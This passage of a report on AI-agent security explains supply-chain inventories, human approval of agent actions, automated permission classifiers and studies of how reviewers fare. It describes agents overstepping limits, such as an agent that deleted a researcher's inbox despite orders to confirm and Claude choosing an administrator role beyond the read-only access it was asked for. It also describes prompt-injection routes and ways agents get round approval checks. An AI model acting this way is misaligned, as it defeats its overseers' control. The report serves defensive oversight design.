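For a model, the equivalent record would list the training data and the steps that produced the weights. An investigator could use it to find which models had been trained on a poisoned dataset. But the record is hard to check. An engineer can often rebuild a program from its source and compare the result with the original file, whereas retraining a large model is very expensive and may not produce exactly the same weights.

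### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components, with their versions and suppliers. It is most useful after somebody discovers a problem. When Postmark warned about the fake server, an organisation with good SBOMs could have searched them for the package and found every affected agent in minutes.

The joint guidance refers buyers to a 2025 edition of the US government's minimum contents for these inventories, which was published for public comment. On 29 July 2026, CISA issued the *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from other countries. The new elements apply to all software, but ASD's ACSC (2026) notes that AI systems may need additional ones.

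The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had already proposed a voluntary list of entries for such an inventory in May. The entries fall into seven groups: the inventory itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. For the procurement agent, the inventory would list the model's producer, version and a hash of its weights, and describe how data moves between the agent and outside services. It would also record where the training data came from and how the developer processed it.

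Much of this depends on what suppliers disclose. If the person compiling the inventory cannot access the model file, as is often the case with a rented model, the entry for its hash should read "unknown". A supplier can also truthfully describe its training data as "public web text", but that description does not help anyone find 250 poisoned documents in the data.

The working group considered adding an entry for a system's level of autonomy, which affects how much damage a compromise could do. It left the entry out, partly because countries may handle the matter differently. An organisation that uses agents could add it, along with the text of each tool description. It would also have to update the inventory whenever an agent loaded a new package, or the list would soon be wrong.

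The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group accepts that an inventory alone doesn't make a supply chain secure. It wants organisations to connect inventories to tools that search for known flaws. Those tools can find a package that somebody has already reported, but not an undiscovered backdoor.

The table applies the measures to the three incidents. The entries are inferences from how each measure works.

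| Measure | Amazon Q extension | Fake Postmark server | ClawHub skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted registry | Little help, since Amazon was a trusted source | Blocks it if someone confirms the publisher | Blocks skills that reviewers reject |
| List of approved versions | Delays the bad version | Delays the bad version | Blocks skills nobody has approved |
| Signature | No help | Exposes the impostor, if users check the name | Identifies a publisher, but not a harmful skill |
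| Build record | Little help, since the official source was altered | Little help, since the impostor controlled the source | Little help with written instructions |
| Bill of materials | Finds affected computers afterwards | Finds affected agents afterwards | Finds affected agents afterwards |

### Limiting what a bad component can do

A patient attacker who publishes a useful tool and behaves well for months could pass every check before installation. Hu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about poisoned models. They consider it more practical to check each of an agent's actions before it runs than to rely on clean training data, which developers can't guarantee. Whatever triggers the poisoned behavior, the agent still has to issue a command, which a sandbox or a list of permitted commands can block. The joint guidance adds that systems should automatically reduce an agent's permissions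 when it behaves unexpectedly.

Such limits would suit the procurement agent's smaller tool. If it only looks up postcodes, the harness can send it only an address and reject any reply that isn't formatted as a postcode. A criminal who took over the tool could still send a parcel to the wrong town, but could no longer pass the agent a request to approve a payment.

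## When guidance requires human approval

Some of an agent's most dangerous actions are also part of its job. A procurement agent has to get vendors paid, so its owner can't block all payments, and a fraudulent payment can look normal enough to pass any filter. For actions like this, most guidance calls for human approval, meaning that a person must allow the action before it runs.

### Approval and four other kinds of involvement

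People use "human in the loop" for several arrangements that give very different protection. One way to tell them apart is by what the agent does when the person is unavailable.

| Kind | What the person does | If the person is away |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | Decides whether one specific action may run | The action waits |
| Approving a plan | Agrees to a list of steps before work begins | The work doesn't start |
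| Watching with power to interrupt | Follows the work and can stop it | The agent carries on |
| Being notified | Receives a message that an action is running or has run | The agent carries on |
| Reviewing afterwards | Checks the record and undoes what can still be undone | Mistakes stand until someone looks |

A plan often leaves out important details. A finance manager could approve "pay this week's invoices" without seeing that one invoice has a new account number. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, separates approval of a plan from approval of single actions. According to Anthropic, a user who accepts a plan then chooses whether to approve each edit or let the agent continue under automated checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve single actions. Users may read plans more carefully,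 or plans may give them more to disagree with.

Watching an agent works only if the person can keep up with it. In *NIST RFI Response*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Mallah (2026) argues that a monitor that can only alert somebody is inadequate for agents that act faster than people respond, and wants the monitor itself to be able to shut the agent down. Weaker still is notification, which AWS, Amazon's cloud business, suggests for medium-risk actions, reserving approval for high-risk or irreversible ones.

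In their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies use "human in the loop" to cover supervision, approval and review, so almost any row of the table could qualify. For high-impact actions, though, they specifically require approval beforehand. Their design advice also recommends live monitoring during a task, and auditing and reversibility after it. These checks are additions to approval, so reviewing logs alone is not enough for high-impact actions.

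### The joint guidance's rules

The agencies want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. High-impact actions should wait until a person has approved them. The agencies recommend checkpoints for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. Systems should quarantine requests to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved them.

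The rule on network traffic is hard to apply literally because an agent that browses the web sends a request for every page it opens, and nobody could approve them all. An organisation would have to allow a list of known sites and require a person's approval only for the others.

The agencies tell organisations to classify each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility to decide which actions need safeguards. They don't define these terms or explain how to combine them. Impact is the harm a wrong action would cause. Likelihood is presumably the chance of that harm, which depends on the circumstances as well as the action. For example, a payment is riskier just after the agent has read a stranger's email. Reversibility depends on how soon somebody notices the mistake. A clerk can restore a vendor's old bank details in a minute, but may never recover a payment sent before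 anyone noticed the change.

A low likelihood is a poor reason to skip approval when the other two criteria support requiring it, because an attacker can repeat a mistake that is rare in ordinary use.

The agencies also propose that who approves an action should depend on its stakes. Several agents would have to approve a moderate-stakes action, and a high-stakes action would also need a person's approval. The agencies give no examples of either level. Requiring several agents to agree can catch a mistake that only one of them makes, such as misreading a total. It gives less protection against prompt injection if they all read the same email, because one text can fool many models, as the 2026 red-teaming competition showed. A checking agent would be more useful if it saw only the order, the delivery record and the proposed payment.

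The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, and one of their design recommendations is that human oversight should stop an agent approved for such tasks from moving on to riskier work by itself. If the organisation had approved the procurement agent only for sorting invoices, the agent would need a person's permission before it tried to pay one.

### Article 14 and Singapore's framework

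Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight but rarely requires approval. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

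Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly requires that people be able to watch, interrupt and reverse what a high-risk system does. It requires confirmation in advance only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two qualified people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Oversight of other high-risk systems must suit their risks, autonomy and context, so approval could still be the right measure for a particular agent. An ordinary purchasing agent is probably not high-risk under the Act. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 at the earliest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

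Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has written guidance specifically for agents. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes four levels of human involvement:

- a person reviews and approves every action;
- a person approves significant steps, such as any payment, and can take over at any time;
- a person approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount;
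- a person only observes, and may audit the work afterwards.

IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes, irreversible and atypical actions, and for any others the user chooses. Its examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. Under a strict reading, a person would have to approve each of the procurement agent's emails and payments, which would leave the agent little to do alone. The third level is more practical for small payments.

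Under the framework, approval requests should also be short and make the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. For some decisions, editing the agent's plan may be more useful than giving a plain yes or no. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that organisations can require a written justification for approving or rejecting.

In one of IMDA's case studies, the automation company Dayos turned similar criteria into rules for an agent that handles internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by the severity of a mistake, its reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, need no engineer. The agent proposes a solution, the user confirms it or objects, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem, but an engineer must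 approve the fix. Dayos does not let the agent work on the remaining 10%, which include changes to security settings and permissions.

Dayos's question about whether review is realistic would be a useful addition to the agencies' three criteria. If nobody can judge an action properly in the time available, an approval step adds delay but little safety. The organisation would do better not to let the agent take that action.

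### When coding agents stop and ask

Makers of coding agents publish detailed rules on what needs review before it runs. The table covers Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Tencent's CodeBuddy, which IMDA uses as a case study.

| Product and setting | What needs review first | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Most file edits, commands and network requests | The user |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Tool calls, with some exceptions | A second model, called the classifier |
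| Codex, "on-request" policy | Anything that goes beyond the sandbox | The user, or a reviewer agent if the user prefers |
| CodeBuddy, default settings | File edits, commands and web requests | The user |

In March 2026, Claude Code still asked by default before every file write and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August, after tests in which auto mode's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. Most interactive sessions now start in auto mode. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

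Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. For high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.

An organisation that wants to follow the joint guidance can't rely on auto mode alone, because a high-impact action runs without a person's approval if the classifier allows it. The organisation can add "ask" rules, which require a person's approval even in auto mode. For agents built with Anthropic's development kit, it can also require approval for a particular tool, even where a user's settings would allow every call.

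OpenAI separates what Codex can do from when it must ask for approval. A sandbox limits which files Codex can change, and network access is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Under OpenAI's "on-request" policy, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks for approval to go beyond it. The sandbox still restricts Codex if it doesn't ask. The limits also stay the same if the user has a second agent review the requests, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains.

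In CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. This reduces interruptions, but a permanent approval is in effect a new rule, because it covers later actions the person has not seen. In Tencent's example, a developer has approved a command that fetches documentation, and CodeBuddy can ask for approval again if a similar command later includes an unexpected extra step.

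The reviewer may also be unavailable. IMDA recommends denying the action by default in that case, and OpenAI gives developers similar advice for reviews that time out. When Claude Code runs without a user present, it starts in Manual mode and denies any call that needs approval, unless a rule or another program approves it. Refusing is safer than proceeding, but it can delay legitimate work. For example, a vendor might charge a late fee because the only approver was on holiday, so the finance department needs a deputy approver.

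### Eight actions of the procurement agent

The table applies the agencies' three criteria to the procurement agent. The ratings are judgements about this one organisation. The last three rows are the hard cases, because each step looks harmless by itself.

| Action | Impact if wrong | Likelihood of harm | Reversible? | Approval first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Low | Low | Nothing to reverse | No |
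| Answer a vendor's question about a delivery | Low | Moderate, because an outsider prompted it | Not once sent | No, if software fills in a standard reply; otherwise yes |
| Approve €900 for a known vendor, matching an order and a delivery record | Low | Low | Often not | No, up to a daily total |
| Change a vendor's bank details | High | High, because fraudsters often try this | The entry is, but payments may not be | Yes, after a call to the vendor |
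| Delete logs of its own actions | High | Low in normal use, higher during an attack | Only if copies exist | Yes, and the request is held |
| Shorten the payment terms on 1,000 vendor records | Low for each, high together | Moderate | Yes, but slowly | Yes, once for the whole batch |
| Open a web address that the agent has put together | High if the address carries confidential prices | Moderate | Not once data has left | Yes, unless the rules already allow that exact address |
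| Ask for a quotation, confirm a quantity, then accept a delivery date | Low for each, high if they amount to an order | Moderate | Perhaps not, once the vendor relies on them | Yes, before the message that commits the company |

Changing one vendor's payment terms from 60 days to 30 does little harm, and a clerk can change them back. Changing them for a thousand vendors could make the company pay most of its bills a month early. At three minutes each, the corrections would take 50 hours, assuming someone kept the old values. A rule applied to each action separately will miss this. AWS recommends that risk ratings account for request frequency and recent anomalies as well as the type of action. The company's software could pause the agent once it has changed, say, 20 vendor records in an hour, and show a person the whole batch. If the software asked about each record separately, the reviewer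 would face a thousand prompts and probably give each one very little thought.

Web requests are difficult to set approval rules for because they look like reading, but the address itself can disclose data such as a contract price. AWS suggests letting read-only operations proceed without approval, which is sensible for an internal database but risky on the open web. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Approval is imperfect, because a reviewer may not recognise that part of a long address encodes a price. Meta's stricter rule, which lets the agent open only addresses from trusted sources, is safer where the job allows it.

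In the last row, no single message has to look like a purchase. Mallah warns that an agent can accumulate data, credentials and influence through individually permitted actions. Spending can build up the same way if an agent splits an order to stay under its €5,000 cap. A limit on total spending would help. IMDA describes a payroll agent with such a limit at the data company Terminal 3. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises a maximum for the combined bank transfer, and hardware blocks anything outside that authorisation.

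A running total works for payments because software can add them up, but promises in emails are much harder to total. The organisation could require the agent to order only through a dedicated tool, with approval above a certain amount, but the agent could still write "we accept" in an ordinary message. During a negotiation, a person may therefore need to approve each free-form message to the vendor.

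### Why the agent shouldn't set the threshold

AWS wants fixed rules to classify the risk of an agent's actions, because it argues that a model that has read the untrusted content behind a request can't do so reliably. The rules can take a model's rating as an optional input, but they check it again. Suppose the procurement agent rated its own actions and sent only the risky ones to a clerk for approval. A fraudster's email that got the agent to change a vendor's bank details could also get it to rate the change as routine, and the clerk would never see the request.

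Approval rules are useful even when there is no attacker. In the Australian gym case, a rule requiring approval for any cancellation would have protected the stranger's reservation, however the agent assessed the risk. Recital 73 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, similarly calls for built-in constraints that the system itself can't override, where appropriate. In its advice on OpenClaw, IMDA recommends enforcing approval through system-level controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" instructions in its prompt.

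Fixed rules also have a weakness, because somebody has to write them before the unusual case arises. Suppose a €900 payment matches an order and a delivery record, so every rule allows it, but that morning the agent read a message in which the vendor said it was recalling the goods. A good clerk would stop and ask, while ordinary code would let the payment through because nobody wrote a rule about recalls. The agencies partly accept this point, since they want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person.

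Both positions can hold if the agent may add requests for approval but never remove any. Let R be the set of actions for which the rules require approval, and A the set for which the agent asks. A person then reviews every action in

R ∪ A

that is, every action in either set. An attacker who hijacks the agent can empty A, but can't take anything out of R. The attacker could also fill A with trivial requests, hoping that a tired clerk will approve a harmful one among them. A limit on the number of requests, after which the agent pauses, would reduce that danger.

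The classifier sometimes has enough context to judge an action too. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude had to set up read-only access to billing information and chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, including whether a code repository is public, because an upload that is routine in a private repository can be a leak in a public one.

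But the more a reviewing model reads of what the agent has read, the more chances an attacker has to influence it. OpenAI advises giving the reviewer the exact action and only the context needed to judge it. For the €900 payment, that context might be the order, the delivery record and the vendor's usual account number. The reviewer would not see the vendor's message about the recall, so it would approve the payment, and only the agent that read the message could object. If the agent did object and a clerk refused the payment, the operators could add a rule that holds payments for recalled goods. The agencies recommend prioritizing the review of high-risk refusals like this one.

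## How well human approval works

Suppose the procurement agent asks a clerk to approve a €4,200 payment to a vendor. This protects the company only if the request arrives before the money leaves and describes the payment that will actually be made. The clerk must also be able to tell a good payment from a bad one, stay alert late in the day, and be free to refuse. Most of the evidence on these conditions comes from coding agents, and nearly all of it is from 2026.

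### Whether the request comes in time

An agent may act without asking for approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when told to. The instruction was only text in a prompt, so no software blocked the deletions.

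People often switch approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 problem reports about agents. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the actions ran under automatic approval. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

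### Whether the request describes what will run

An approval request for a coding agent usually shows a command, but the command's effect can depend on files that the reviewer doesn't see. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the same standard command in two projects. In one, the command deletes only temporary files, but in the other, the project's build script makes it delete the source code and its history.

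Caper, a system for reviewing agents' commands, first runs the command in a sandbox and withholds the output from the agent. It then gives a reviewer a short report of which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state. In tests of Caper, the reviewer was a language model, though a person could read the same report.

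Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool hid a harmful action. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper also wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The method only works for actions that software can undo, so Caper cuts off the sandbox's network access and cannot rehearse actions such as a real bank transfer.

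### Whether reviewers notice

Several recent studies measured whether people catch a hijacked or mistaken agent. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), programmers worked with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. The table compares their results with those of Yan and Anthropic.

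| Study | Participants | Task | Problems caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 303 people, mostly frequent AI users | Three tasks each, such as choosing a job candidate, with a hijacked agent | 8.6%, with only a general notice at the start |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | A coding session in which one permission request showed a dangerous command | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Two tasks each with a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal | 39% (28 of 71) |
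| Yan | 34 people outside the software industry | Approving 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had asked for | 59.6% |

Much of the variation comes from what participants could see. In Li and colleagues' study, evidence of an attack was often hidden, as in a concealed note in a CV, and nobody had asked participants to look for it. Yan's participants read a plain description of each action and only had to compare it with the assigned tasks. Even then, 88% let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport, while 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some participants may have wanted the call, so the 59.6% probably understates how well they judged.

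Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught a problem. Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and participants gave a 4 or 5 on 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect. Time spent was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

Participants readily found defects that made an automatic check fail. The extra care they took after a failed check may not have lasted. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and some tasks were much harder than others.

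Technical skill helped in one study but not in the other. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects, while beginners resolved 17%. In Li and colleagues' study, technical professionals noticed attacks slightly less often than other people (6.8% against 9.6%). Expertise may help more with defects because finding them requires understanding the code, whereas noticing that an agent has been hijacked requires suspecting it even when it seems competent.

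Li and colleagues also tested warnings. A reminder beside every reply raised the share of people who noticed something wrong to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25%. The interrupting alert helped most when the output was easy to check. For a cover letter, the share rose from 6.3% to 40%, but for a mailbox task it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the exact effects are uncertain. The interrupting alert also appeared only when the output was suspicious, which assumes that software can already detect the problem.

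A better display of an agent's actions may make reviewers faster without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three 12-person studies of ways to show what a web-browsing agent had done. The final design cut the time people took to find errors by 0.65 standard deviations, but accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations. People who missed an error were more confident in the agent, by 0.85 standard deviations. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

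### Whether reviewers are still paying attention

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence because every tester saw a command that they should have refused. Even early in a session, testers blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands, and fatigue reduced that to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make the automated alternative its default.

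Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also recall clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The paper warns against reading repeated approval as a sign of growing trust. Users may approve requests because they are tired, so a tool that infers their preferences from past clicks might get those preferences wrong.

Experienced users also oversee agents differently. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which new Claude Code users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki, which summarises the same study, the share passes 40% after about 750 sessions, while the rate at which users interrupt Claude rises from 5% to about 9%. Some users have evidently moved from approving each step to watching and interrupting, so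 the rise in automatic approval isn't all due to neglect.

Psychologists described these problems long before AI agents existed. Dissanayake and colleagues trace them to Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", the observation that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the practice they need to take over. Later research documented automation bias and found that people monitor a machine less closely when it is usually right. Frequent warnings also make people less attentive, an effect known as alert fatigue. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

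### Whether the reviewer can refuse

Refusing a request either stops the work or makes the agent try another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to seek alternatives after a denial, so one refusal may lead to several more requests. A clerk with vendors waiting to be paid therefore has a reason to click "approve" even when something looks odd.

More choices than yes and no would make refusing easier. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes six: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. If only half the goods had arrived, the clerk could cut the €4,200 payment to €2,100 or defer it until the rest came. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can already hand control to a person, who changes the details of an action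 before it runs.

### What banks do when a customer pays

Banks have to protect customers from malicious software that changes a payment after the customer has entered it. EU rules on online payments require the bank to show the customer the amount and the payee, and to tie the customer's confirmation to both. If either changes afterwards, the confirmation no longer works. Many banks show the details in an app on the customer's phone, where malicious software on the computer can't alter them.

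An organisation could build the same protection around the procurement agent:

1. The harness reads the amount, vendor and account number from the tool call that is waiting to run, not from the agent's description of it.
2. It shows them to the clerk on a page that the model can't write to, along with facts from the finance system, such as when the account number last changed.
3. The clerk's approval covers only a hash of those details and expires after a few minutes.
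4. The payment system computes the hash again and rejects the payment if anything differs.

Approval of €4,200 for one account could then not be used to pay €4,900 or to pay anyone else. A case from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues illustrates why the details should come from the system that carries out the action. An agent ordering food logged three items as added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two.

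It is harder to tie an approval to a specific command than to a specific payment, because a script can change after it is approved and before it runs. Caper avoids this by running the command only once, in a sandbox, before the reviewer approves the result.

Tying the approval to the payment doesn't help a bank customer whom a fraudster has persuaded to pay, because the customer sees the correct amount and payee and confirms. The clerk would have the same problem if a fraudster had got the vendor's bank details changed a week earlier. Many banks therefore also check whether the payee's name matches the name on the account. The company can call the vendor on a number it already had on file.

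### Fewer requests and a second approver

Yan used two more groups to test whether sending fewer requests would reduce fatigue and improve decisions. In one group, a model handled eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to participants, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked those seven 53.9% of the time, no better than the people who reviewed all 18.

The other group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Approval requests fell from 18 to about 11, but after statistical adjustment, the share of actions going too far that this group blocked was 20 percentage points lower than for the people asked about every action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the software asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far.

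Yan's participants spent only about two minutes on permissions, too little for much fatigue, so reducing the number of requests might still help over a working day. Anthropic's results suggest the benefit may be limited, because its testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start. The content of each request probably matters as much as the number of requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing users whether they could recover from the action. Yan also describes a scheme from *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) that reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its inputs.

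Another fix is to require two people to approve each request. If their mistakes were independent, the formula for repeated attacks would apply. Two reviewers who each caught 13.6% of bad requests, as Anthropic's testers did, would together catch about 25%. At Yan's rate of 59.6%, they would catch about 84%. Real pairs would do worse, because people looking at the same screen tend to miss the same things and each may rely on the other to be careful. The second person adds more by checking something different. For example, one clerk could compare the payment with the order and delivery record while another calls the vendor to check the account number.

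### Letting software review the requests

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or anything the tools returned. The agent therefore can't argue for its own action, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. A quick filter judges each action first, and a slower stage reconsiders only what the filter flags. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

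| Test set | Error | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions beyond what the user had authorised | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

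In the August experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the 1,053 commands that the testers had seen, including 800 that a person had approved. People stopped six of the 116 commands that auto mode would have allowed, so 110 would still have run if both had had to approve. For this kind of command, adding an ordinary reviewer to the classifier would have made almost no difference.

Auto mode does much worse when the user's request is vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested it on 128 requests that deliberately left the target or the level of risk unclear, and it let through 81% of the actions that went too far. One reason is that auto mode doesn't review edits to files inside the project, and agents often edited those files to get the same result as a command. Among the actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable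 ones. The test was designed to be hard, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, but real users also write vague requests.

A test commissioned by Anthropic provides only weak evidence that auto mode prevents prompt injection. All 720 attack attempts against Anthropic's latest models failed in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against those models without a reviewer, so auto mode had little left to prevent. The same test provides better evidence for OpenAI's Codex, where a reviewing model cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but wants more independent confirmation. He would still rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

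### What each mistake costs

When auto mode wrongly blocks an action, the agent often loses only a minute or so finding another route, but wrongly allowing one may result in a deleted database. The two kinds of mistake trade off against each other. In the March figures, the quick filter alone misses fewer dangerous actions than the full system, but it blocks about 20 times as many harmless ones.

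Which setting is better depends on the costs. Let *d* be the share of actions that are dangerous, *H* the cost of allowing one and *R* the cost of blocking a harmless one. The quick filter alone is the better choice if

*d* × (0.17 − 0.066) × *H* > (1 − *d*) × (0.085 − 0.004) × *R*

If one action in a thousand is dangerous, this holds once *H* is more than about 780 times *R*. If each needless block wastes a minute, the stricter setting is worthwhile when a dangerous action would set work back by more than 13 hours. Losing a live database would easily do that, but losing a scratch file wouldn't. The calculation leaves out annoyance, and users who are blocked too often may turn the reviewer off.

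For the procurement agent, by contrast, a needless refusal might delay a payment by a day and bring a late fee, while a wrongful approval could lose the whole payment. Since the agent makes far fewer payments than a coding agent makes tool calls, the company can use a strict reviewer and send what it blocks to a clerk.

### Who is responsible after a bad approval

Li and colleagues call the user the last line of defence, because no technical safeguard is fully reliable. The classifier's mistakes are another reason to keep a person involved in some decisions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action, which the user could have confirmed or denied.

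Critics reply that careful review is rare, and that approval mainly produces a record of who approved what. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue that the usual summaries of an agent's steps create an "illusion of accountability". Yan's results support this, since participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, including the group that blocked the least. If a clerk approves 300 requests a day and one turns out to be fraudulent, the log will show that the clerk approved it. The company may then discipline the clerk without changing the process.

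Critics of human approval are right about long streams of commands, where reviewers' measured performance is poor and software does better. Their case is weaker when a person approves only a few large payments a day, sees the details on a trustworthy screen and has time to call the vendor. Approval plausibly works better under those conditions, but no study in the table tested them.

It makes sense to hold reviewers responsible only for what they could see and had time to check. UK payment rules protect the approver further. Since October 2024, they have generally required banks and other payment firms to reimburse consumers whom a fraudster tricked into approving a bank transfer, up to a limit, unless the consumer was grossly negligent. This gives the firms, which can also spot suspicious accounts, a reason to improve the confirmation screens they design.

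A company can test its own approval process by repeating Anthropic's experiment, occasionally sending clerks a request that they should refuse and that can't run even if they approve it. If most clerks approve it, disciplining one of them after a real fraud would be unfair and wouldn't prevent another fraud. The log should also record what the screen showed, how long the clerk had it open and how many requests came before it, so that an investigator can tell whether the clerk was careless or never had a chance to notice the problem.

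## How the guidance builds on earlier cybersecurity frameworks

Much of the advice on AI agents adapts older security measures, such as having a second person approve large payments. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want organisations to manage agents within the cybersecurity frameworks they already use. Those organisations can then rely on staff who know the framework and auditors who check compliance with it. But these frameworks are based on assumptions about accounts, users and software that don't always hold for an agent.

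### Four frameworks

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Each control has a code, such as AC-6 for least privilege, and a number in brackets after the code marks an addition to the control. AC-3 requires a system to enforce its access rules, and AC-3(2), dual authorisation, requires two authorised people to approve certain actions. An organisation starts with a low, moderate or high baseline set of controls, depending on how much harm a failure would do, and adjusts the set to suit its systems.

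Under zero trust, which NIST set out in SP 800-207, a system does not trust a request merely because of where it comes from, such as a computer inside the office. The system checks who sent the request and whether they have permission to access what they requested.

The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) lists practices for producing software with fewer flaws, such as protecting code from tampering, testing it before release and fixing flaws found later. NIST has added a version for generative AI, SP 800-218A. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, SP 800-218A identifies the security-critical parts of a model and good practices for protecting them.

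The Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is broader and less technical. It groups outcomes for an organisation to aim for under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) is a draft "community profile" that picks out the outcomes that matter most for AI.

### Assumptions that agents strain

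The new advice in the table comes from the joint guidance, NIST's January outline (2026) for adapting SP 800-53 to predictive AI, and NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for a May meeting on agents and zero trust. The assumptions are inferences from how each control or framework works.

| Old control | Assumption | What an agent changes | New advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Somebody can list the access a job needs | The agent works out its steps as it goes | Apply the control to agents as well as people, and expect their access needs to change (NIST's outline) |
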